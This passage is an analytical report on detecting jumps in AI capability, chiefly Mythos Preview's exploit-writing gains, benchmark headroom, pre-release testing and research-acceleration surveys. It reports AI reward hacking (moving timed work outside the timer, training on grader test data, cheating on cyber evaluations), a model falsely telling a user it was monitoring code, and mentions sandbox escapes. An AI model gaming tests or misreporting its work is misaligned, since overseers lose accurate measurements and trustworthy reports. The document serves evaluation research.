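| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The early checkpoint was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. As in the earlier example of a 32-step job, the average shows a solid gain but not the new ability to finish the whole task.

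Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If GPT-5.5 and the later checkpoint were equally good at The Last Ones, a result at least as favourable to the checkpoint as 6 successes to 3 would still occur about 18% of the time. The same calculation for Cooling Tower gives about 11%. Both results favour the checkpoint, but neither is enough on its own to show that it is better.

The doubling from 3 to 6 completions also takes less improvement than it seems. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need 96.3% reliability per step to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% to finish 60%. Its mistake rate per step would have fallen by slightly more than half.

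The simulated networks have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. However, the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have improved its results.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

Some people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. If so, Anthropic had exaggerated the jump, since the release of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI collected the public evidence and traced the disagreement to two causes.

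Many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were saturated, so they left little room for a difference to show. People were also using the name Mythos Preview for different models. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, and Epoch AI found that its cyber abilities were very close to those of GPT-5.5. The version that Project Glasswing's partners received on April 7 was much stronger.

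AISI's first report gave Mythos Preview 3 completions out of 10, the same as GPT-5.5 later achieved. AISI did not publish results for the newer checkpoint until May, so for about a month its published figures described a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were using. Readers could not tell this from the scores, because both checkpoints had the same name. AISI concluded that a large jump can occur between versions of one model, without a new release.

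AISI's cyber time horizons could not settle the dispute either. AISI calculates them at an 80% success rate, using tasks that take an expert up to 12 hours. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth every time once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

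In February, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Both models were well above that trend, but the tasks were too short to measure by how much.

### Harder tests of exploit writing

Anthropic's Firefox test left much more room for scores to rise. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla then fixed. Anthropic used the old version to test how well models could write exploits. It gave each model a set of crashes in 50 categories and ran five trials per category, 250 in total. A trial earned full marks if the model ran its own code and half marks if it gained only partial control.

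Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control 29 more times. Those are 72% and 12% of 250 trials.

These trials provide far fewer than 250 independent pieces of evidence, because nearly every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever category it started from. The rise from under 1% to 72% may therefore mostly reflect the model learning to exploit those two bugs. When Anthropic repeated the test without them, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

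Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better after Anthropic removed the two best bugs. Anthropic suspects the model had recognised them as promising and wasted its effort on them. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a success did not amount to breaking into Firefox as people use it.

Two harder public tests appeared within weeks of the announcement. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark had been difficult enough before then. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives credit for up to 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses.

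Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model using the same scaffolding reached it on any. One other entry, which used its developer's own scaffolding, reached it on two. A benchmark that only tested whether models could trigger the flaws would have given them nearly equal scores.

On ExploitGym, the set of 898 vulnerabilities described earlier, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15, within two hours per task. The next table compares these two models on four tests, allowing for ceilings of 95% on CyberGym and 65% on ExploitGym when converting to logits.

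| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 74% | 83% | 9 | 0.7 |
| The Last Ones, average steps (early checkpoint) | 50% | 69% | 19 | 0.8 |
| ExploitGym | 1.7% | 17.5% | 16 | 2.6 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | under 1% | 72% | about 72 | about 6 |

A logit on one test isn't necessarily equivalent to a logit on another, so the last column doesn't rank the gains exactly. But the gain on ExploitGym is smaller than the gain on The Last Ones in points and about three times as large in logits. The largest gains in logits came on the two tests that required a complete exploit.

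SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test of stealing simulated funds from blockchain programs, shows how a capped test can make a leading model look ordinary. Mythos Preview exploited all twelve programs in the updated version and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Revenue on this test had been doubling every 0.7 months among recent Anthropic models, and at that pace a 75% lead equals less than three weeks of progress. But Mythos Preview had no programs left to exploit, and a few large thefts account for much of the total, so the 75% figure is a poor measure of its lead.

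ExploitBench and ExploitGym use flaws that developers have already fixed, so a model may have read about some of them in training. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions when working on known Linux flaws. Memory may therefore explain some successes, although Opus 4.6 would have had much of the same material to draw on. The updated SCONE-bench avoids this problem by using only exploits reported after every tested model's training data ended.

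### Seven months ahead of the trend

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, using the same method as for its general index. Its results compare the two models with the trend since early 2025:

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 7 | 3–13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1–5 |

Mythos Preview is fairly certain to be ahead, since even the low end of the interval gives it a three-month lead. The size of the lead is uncertain because the interval extends to thirteen months. The intervals for the two models also overlap slightly. The central estimate is a little above the five months by which the model exceeded the trend on Anthropic's general index, the AECI.

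Much of the model's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. Two of these were not yet public when Anthropic announced the model, so an index calculated on April 7 would have shown a smaller jump. The June index may still understate the jump. Epoch AI had to leave out the three completions of Cooling Tower because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

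The scores in the index were not all comparable. Epoch AI read some of them off charts, and the benchmarks allow from one to sixteen attempts per task. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, though the benchmark's designers checked the transcripts. These problems justify widening the interval, but they don't account for a tenfold difference on ExploitGym.

Later evidence supports the finding of a jump. In July, AISI ranked the April results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* puts both Mythos and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend in its cyber index. Because models from two developers are now above that trend, Mythos Preview looks less like an exception, and the trend is a worse guide to future models.

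### Is it also better at finding flaws?

The most striking evidence on finding vulnerabilities comes from Epoch AI, which counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The count depends on how much people search and how good their tools are. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI funded a similar effort. If organisations had searched 3.6 times as much with no better tools, and each search had found as much as before, the count would have risen as much as it did in May. Nobody has published how much searching was done, so the counts can't show that the model's ability jumped.

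In one of Anthropic's own tests, which controls for effort better, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source software. They graded the worst crash it could cause from tier 1 to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers, and Mythos Preview produced 595. Opus 4.6 never reached tier 5, while Mythos Preview reached it ten times. If the two models had been equally likely to reach that tier, the chance of all ten coming from Mythos Preview would have been about one in a thousand.

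The model found somewhat more than twice as many basic crashes as its predecessor, a gain of about 0.9 logits, and also achieved something its predecessor never did. This is good evidence that its skill at exploiting flaws improved more than its skill at finding them. The comparison doesn't fully equalise spending, because a run may cost more with one model than with the other.

The sceptics' strongest example is curl, a program for transferring data that runs in billions of devices. Its developers had already used several AI tools, which led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year. In May, they received a Mythos scan of the code that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg, the lead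 developer, saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI inferred that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview would otherwise have found in curl. Later counts make that less certain. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. Stack.watch's *Curl Haxx Curl* counts nine published in all of 2025. Some of the 81 came before the May scan, but a November scan by another Anthropic service led to five more. The single scan in May had evidently not exhausted the code, so its modest result may reflect limited searching as well as limited ability.

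Even these counts depend on a standard that has changed. The November scan reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which curl's developers classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, partly because they were overwhelmed with accurate AI-assisted reports. Under the old standard, they would probably have accepted more of the 45 as vulnerabilities.

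### Recognising a flaw and searching for one

Another sceptical argument is that much smaller models can spot the same flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by the security company AISLE, reports that all eight models the company tested detected a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system. One of those models uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE had given the models the relevant code, a description of the flaw and hints about its type. Results were also uneven on an older flaw in another system, OpenBSD. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that in one replication Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

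Recognizing flaws is much easier than searching for them because most code is sound. Suppose one file in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and a model flags every flawed file but also 5% of the sound ones. It will raise about 50 false alarms for each real flaw. A model that also catches every flaw but wrongly flags only 0.5% of sound files will raise about five. Both would score 100% on a test made up only of flawed files.

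A low rate of false alarms is therefore a large practical advantage, and Epoch AI thinks this is where Mythos Preview improved most at finding flaws. A model that can write exploits can use them to check whether suspected flaws are real. Carlini and colleagues report that hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Curl's developers were much less satisfied with the ratings they received, though they had far fewer reports, all about one unusually well-tested program.

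A fairer test would have models search without hints. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog "I've done some things", describes a small benchmark that does this. Its designer collected nine bugs that Mythos had found, checked that other models could understand each one when pointed to it, and then had models look for them unaided.

Better scaffolding, the software around a model, can also help it find more flaws. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a researcher who reproduced findings like Anthropic's with ordinary commercial models and a specialised workflow. If older models could have found many of these flaws with better scaffolding, measurements in early 2026 understated their ability, and part of the apparent jump came from better methods.

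A jump in exploit writing is therefore well established. The evidence also supports an improvement in finding flaws, especially in the accuracy of reports, but not yet a departure from the trend. Anthropic has since reported further gains in finding flaws with Mythos 5.2 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### Newer findings about the tests themselves

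Since the spring, testers have found problems that can raise or lower cyber scores. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can inflate their scores.

The size of the jump on ExploitGym depends on which successes are counted. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them through a different vulnerability from the intended one. Opus 4.6 captured 36, including 21 through a different vulnerability. Mythos Preview therefore captured about six times as many flags overall, and about ten times as many through the intended vulnerability.

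Limits on how much computation models can use in a test tend to hide a jump. Recent models benefit most from extra computation, so a low limit narrows their lead over older ones. AISI found that raising the limit changes both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress. It keeps the low limit in its time-horizon tests because, without it, the best models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated.

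AISI also compares models by time lag, which doesn't require choosing a scale. It found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

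## Harder tests, earlier testing and evidence from use

ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two of the tests that best revealed Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, were not yet public when Anthropic announced the model. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for six weeks. Outsiders could have recognised the jump sooner with harder tests ready in advance, access to the model before its announcement, or good data on what people were achieving with it.

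### Placing items above the frontier

A test made only of items that the best model solves about half the time is the most sensitive at first, but it stops being useful within a few model generations. Designers therefore also need items that are far too hard for current models.

The table compares two tests of 400 items each. On the first, every item's difficulty equals the best current model's ability. On the second, the difficulties are spread evenly from that level to eight logits above it, which is 40 months of progress at the rate of 0.2 logits a month used in the earlier examples. The figures in brackets give each gain in standard errors.

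| Ability above today's best model | All items equally hard | Items spread over eight logits |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 2 logits | 50.0% to 88.1% (12.8) | 8.7% to 26.6% (6.8) |
| From 2 to 4 logits | 88.1% to 98.2% (5.8) | 26.6% to 50.0% (7.0) |
| From 4 to 6 logits | 98.2% to 99.8% (2.2) | 50.0% to 73.4% (7.0) |
| From 6 to 8 logits | 99.8% to 99.97% (0.8) | 73.4% to 91.3% (6.8) |

The spread-out test is only about half as sensitive at first, but its sensitivity hardly changes over the whole range. It can also measure the size of a large jump. A model that improved by six logits and one that improved by eight would score almost the same on the first test, but 18 points apart on the spread-out test.

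The longer a test has to last, the further above the frontier its items should go. Suppose designers need six months to build a test, want to use it for a year, and want it to still measure a jump equal to ten months of progress at the end of that year. The hardest items must then be 28 months of progress, or 5.6 logits, above the best model when work starts. A test with less headroom may be near saturation by the time it is ready.

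Keeping questions private does not remove the need for harder ones. But the hardest questions are also the most difficult to check for faults, and models may score zero on unsolved problems for a long time.

### Scores without an upper limit

Another way to get headroom is to use tasks on which a model can always do better, such as making a program run faster. Anthropic's suite of automated AI-research tasks included several of these. Anthropic originally used the suite to rule out the danger that a model could speed up AI research, since a model that failed the tasks probably lacked the skills to do so. By April 2026, its recent models had passed nearly all the thresholds, so it could no longer use the suite to rule out that danger.

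In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore dropped the tasks scored between 0 and 1, which no longer separated recent models. It kept those it described as unbounded. The table shows five of them and how much human work Anthropic considers equivalent to a given score. A kernel is a small routine that does heavy calculation on a chip.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
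|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speed-up (best run) | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Language-model training speed-up (average) | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | over 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot (highest score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | over 12 = 4 hours |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | under 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

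Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor in every row, which saturated tests could not have shown. Some of these scores still have limits, though. A compiler can't pass more than 100% of its tests, a forecasting error can't fall below zero, and the hardware limits how fast any program can run.

The kernel result is also weak evidence that Mythos Preview is a better model than Opus 4.6. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached a speed-up of 427×, more than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard scaffold. Changing the software around the older model thus made as much difference as the apparent jump between the two models.

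Removing the upper limit doesn't solve the problem of units either. On the training task, the average speed-up rose by 17.5 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months apart, and by another 17.9 with Mythos Preview two months later. At the earlier rate, the second gain would have taken 2.6 months measured in raw speed-up, which puts Mythos Preview slightly ahead of trend, but only 1.5 months measured by the logarithm of the speed-up, which puts it slightly behind. A trend from two models is a poor baseline, but neither calculation gives a lead close to the five months on Anthropic's general index.

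The model also gamed two of the tasks. In the training task, it found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the real work into it, so the timer measured only a lookup. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded the affected trials, and people checked every run that set a top score.

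Cheating can distort an open-ended score much more than a capped one. On a test of 20 pass-or-fail tasks, a model that cheats on one gains at most five percentage points. But a fake speed-up can be any size, and Anthropic reports the best run on the kernel task, so one undetected cheat would determine the result.

Counting only the best run also rewards luck. During ordinary use at Anthropic, Mythos Preview finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, hoping for a fast measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the program usually took about 7.58. That was about two standard deviations faster than usual, while the fastest of a hundred repeat runs would usually be about two and a half standard deviations faster, so the "improvement" was no larger than chance would produce. Using the average or median of a fixed number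 of runs avoids this problem.

Anthropic used the unbounded scores only briefly. In May, seven weeks after the Mythos Preview report, it stopped publishing results for the whole suite, saying it would focus on more direct measures of how much AI speeds up research.

### The price of long tasks

Harder tests cost more to build. In early 2026, a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, estimated the cost of adding fifty 32-hour tasks to METR's time-horizon suite. Having two people do each task to establish how long it takes would require over 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. By comparison, academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA had cost about a hundred thousand dollars.

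Fifty tasks is still a small sample. Suppose a model with a 32-hour time horizon passes half of them. At Opus 4.6's slope, a model with twice the horizon would pass about 60%, a gain of one standard error, and one with four times the horizon would pass about 69%, a gain of two. If horizons double every four months, the million-dollar test could detect eight months of progress but not four.

Testers can save much of this money if they only want to know whether a new model outperforms older ones. They need to time humans on the tasks to express a model's ability in hours, but they can compare models without these timings by running them all on the same tasks. They would still have to write the tasks and make sure that each can be solved.

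The same researcher predicted that if progress continues at the current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities. This is plausible, given how quickly AI outgrew Anthropic's research tasks and METR's longest ones. But ruling out a danger is harder than detecting a jump, because it requires the model to fail tasks that are easier than the dangerous activity. A test can reveal a jump as long as the new model scores clearly higher than the trend predicts, even if that model is already dangerous.

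### Testing before release

Even a perfect test can't give early warning if testers run it late. Suppose a model takes four months to train, and its developer then uses it internally for six weeks before releasing it. If an ability appears near the start of training, a developer that tests only at release will discover it more than five months later. If the developer instead tests a checkpoint every month, and each round of testing takes two weeks, it will discover the ability within about six weeks.

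Testing more often multiplies the total cost of evaluation. Epoch AI's benchmark run of GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems cost roughly $20,000, so testing ten checkpoints the same way would cost about $200,000. A large developer can easily afford that, but it is a serious expense for a non-profit evaluator.

A checkpoint's low score is also hard to interpret, because developers teach models many of their skills in the last stages of training. An unfinished model may do badly on a task that the finished one can manage. To measure a jump, a developer should compare each checkpoint with the previous model at the same stage of training. Outsiders rarely have the older checkpoints this requires.

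Anthropic says it already generally tests several snapshots of a model during training, and bases its risk decision on both the versions it might release and the trends during training. Its published results come from the final snapshot unless it says otherwise, so readers don't see when an ability appeared.

Anthropic saw early signs during Mythos Preview's training that the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use, to make sure the model would not damage its systems. Staff began using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the public heard of the model.

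Those six weeks also affect the size of the jump. Dating the model from its first internal use instead of its announcement would raise its lead on Anthropic's index from 5.1 months to about 6.5. This assumes that the February version was as good as the later one and that earlier models spent no time in internal use. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Still, analysts who compare models by release date can mistake a change in how long a company holds a model back for a change in the speed of progress.

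Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already discussed. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports covering all its models, but not necessarily one for each new model. Because release triggers the requirement, the public gets little warning of a capability jump in a model that Anthropic is still using only internally.

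OpenAI also found signs of a jump during development. Its post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes preliminary evidence on August 7 that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's safety framework. OpenAI then required staff to run Astra only in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning for Astra-class models fell by 59%.

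Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. A false alarm would therefore have delayed work on Astra but wasted little of OpenAI's computing power. That makes it easier to justify acting on early, uncertain test results, at least when the response is a temporary restriction.

### What outside evaluators can see

METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its announcement. Other outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name, gave an early snapshot of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depends on five key insights. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the four insights. The testers had too little time to let the model run many experiments, so its result is a lower bound.

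Time pressure can make a jump in capability look smaller than it is. Testing an early snapshot can do the same, as the UK AI Security Institute's first results for Mythos Preview showed.

Some evaluators can now examine the company as well as the model. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

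*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises METR's main result as a doubling of capability progress between October 2025 and October 2026, based on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. If that means those twelve months brought twice as much progress as before, the five-month step at Mythos Preview accounts for less than half of the increase. Anthropic's September scores had shown no lasting acceleration after that step, but their margins of error were wide.

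METR's inside access therefore seems to have revealed an acceleration that the published scores did not show. But outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusion, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

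### First impressions and staff surveys

People who use a model can notice a jump before anyone has built a suitable test. In their first weeks with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff made several claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified.

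Anthropic admits that it followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed. Even so, early enthusiasm is a good reason to run a test, but it doesn't reliably show how large a jump is.

Anthropic nevertheless based its risk decision mainly on everyday use. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers because staff had used the model extensively and found that it was not close to doing so. The company published examples of failures to support this judgement. In one, a user twice asked the model to fact-check a tutorial it had written and still found errors afterwards. Such examples show a model's weaknesses, but they don't measure how often it fails or how much it has improved.

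Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of reaching that level after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

One yes out of 18 is compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to about 27%. If four out of 18 said yes in the next survey, the difference could easily be chance, because two equally capable models would produce a split at least that favourable to the newer one about 17% of the time. A survey of this size can therefore reveal only a very large jump. Anthropic did not run another survey for Opus 4.8 in May.

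METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey itself.

### From faster work to faster progress

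In response to another survey question, Anthropic's technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Anthropic doesn't take this to mean that research progresses four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that progress would double only if the productivity gain were roughly ten times larger.

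If progress is proportional to productivity raised to some power, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the power is 0.55. By October, according to O'Shei, staff were informally reporting a twelvefold productivity gain. The table shows how much faster progress would be in each case if compute stayed the same.

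| Reported productivity gain | Progress with a power of 0.19 | Progress with a power of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (April) | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 times (October) | 1.6 times | 3.9 times |

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is reached when AI roughly doubles progress. The April survey answers are well below that threshold under one assumption and slightly above it under the other. Even a perfectly accurate survey could not establish whether the threshold has been reached without better evidence on how research depends on labour and computing power.

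The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much AI contributed. Tadepalli reports METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration over the past year. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. When Tadepalli counts the growth in computing power separately, AI's share falls below half.

Survey answers also depend on what people are asked to compare. METR (2026) distinguishes between speed and value in a survey of technical workers. For example, a researcher who used AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time would show a large gain in speed but a small gain in value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

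OpenAI asked its researchers a more concrete question: what would they give up to keep frontier coding agents? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If a researcher considers six colleagues with the agents as good as ten without them, that implies each person produces about 1.7 times as much with the agents. This is far below the gains reported at Anthropic. The companies and questions differ, and OpenAI's researchers may have assumed that they could fall back on weaker agents, but people probably also exaggerate less when asked about trade-offs.

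### Controlled studies

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in their own software projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. But they took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 40%).

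Those tools are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The gap between what people believed and what was measured is the more lasting finding. If people always overestimated AI's help by the same factor, repeated surveys could still show a jump, but nobody knows whether the error stays the same from one model to the next.

Controlled studies become harder to run as AI becomes more useful. Programmers may leave out tasks they don't want to do without AI, and these are likely to be the tasks on which it helps most. The measured benefit would then be too small and could stay flat while the real benefit grew. METR (2026) described such selection problems in February and proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more participants would follow the rules.

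METR's later pilot comparing Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 avoids much of this problem because everyone does the same task, so no one can choose work that suits AI. The pilot found a 1.8-fold speed-up, but METR has no comparable figure for earlier pairs of models, so we can't tell from this result whether Fable 5 was ahead of the trend.

The pilot's result also came late. Fable 5 was the leading model in June, but METR published the result on November 30, after two newer versions had appeared. A study that takes five months can confirm that a jump happened, but it is too slow to give much warning.

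A developer can run such trials before release. For its April report, Anthropic had biologists write a detailed laboratory protocol, which graders checked for 18 critical failures. Participants averaged 4.3 failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The 28 participants, including a control group that had only the internet, spent up to 448 hours in total, about a seventh of the human work needed for METR's fifty hypothetical tasks.

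But the groups were small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and 10 using Opus 4.6. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The earlier group had four days instead of three, though everyone had the same 16 working hours. Differences in schedule or participants can therefore affect results as much as a difference between successive models.

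### OpenAI's measure of research tasks

OpenAI collects larger samples more quickly from its researchers' ordinary work. An AI classifier examines their sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. In the September version, OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, excluding these tasks makes the success rate too high.

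OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, updated the measure. EconoTimes gives these rates of success without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.0 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.3 |

None of these rates is close to zero or 100%, so the measure has room to show a jump. The gains are 0.15 to 0.18 logits a month, but we can't tell from two dates whether the improvement was steady or came all at once when researchers started using a new model. Monthly figures, with the dates new models arrived, would be much more useful.

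Success depended heavily on the type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That is too pessimistic, since some of the other 75% may have succeeded with human help. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group needed at least one intervention.

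The classifier could also overcount successes, especially on monitoring tasks. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly told a user it was watching proposed code changes when nothing was running. The user found the problems before Claude did. A classifier that relied on the agent's own account would count such a task as a success.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose they assigned only the two types of work above. If monitoring rose from 30% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 57%, even though the agents had not improved. Conversely, researchers who discover that a new model is much better may give it harder work, so the success rate stays level despite a real jump in capability. Sorting tasks by length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because two four-hour tasks can differ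 greatly in how hard they are for AI.

A small fixed set of tasks would help separate the two effects. OpenAI could keep a sample of old requests, along with the code from the time, and give them to each new model. The sample would eventually become too easy, but until then, any change in the success rate would come from the models or their scaffolding, not from what researchers chose to delegate.

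Spending figures are available even faster. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, which was 62% higher than in September. Spending has no ceiling, and it can rise within days if researchers find a new model more useful. But OpenAI notes that it also rises when they switch to a more expensive model or when agents use more computing power for the same work. So a sudden rise is a reason to test the model, but it isn't by itself evidence of a jump in capability.

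All these figures come from OpenAI and describe its own models. OpenAI chose the classifier, the task categories and the dates. It had also publicly set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September, and it says these measurements show it has met that goal. It has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research, but EconoTimes reports that it gave no date for its own next update.

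## Statistics that pick out rare successes and raise an alarm

A model can often solve a hard item on a small fraction of tries before it can solve it reliably. If its success rate is 1 in 500, ten tries have only a 2% chance of producing a success, while 1,500 tries have a 95% chance. A test that gives the model one try per item will almost always miss such an ability, but more tries, or a better use of the results, can reveal it.

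### Trying each item many times

If the success rate is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If all *n* tries fail, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n* for *n* above about 30. The bound is 0.2% after 1,500 failures and 26% after ten.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses repeated sampling to track progress at success rates too low for ordinary scoring to detect. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to an item until *r* of them are right, then estimates the success rate as *r*/*K*, where *K* is the number of tries. The experiments set *r* to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 tries. Easy items need only a try or two, so most of the computing goes to the hard ones.

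The team trained two series of small models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. For a model with *N* parameters, they expected a success rate of exp(−*cN*<sup>−*α*</sup>), with *c* and *α* fitted separately for each item. They fitted the curves to the smaller models' results and used them to predict those of the largest. When an item had too few successes to fit, they estimated its success rate from the probability the models assigned to the right answer.

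| Test | Training data | Predicted score | Actual score | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Code and text | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
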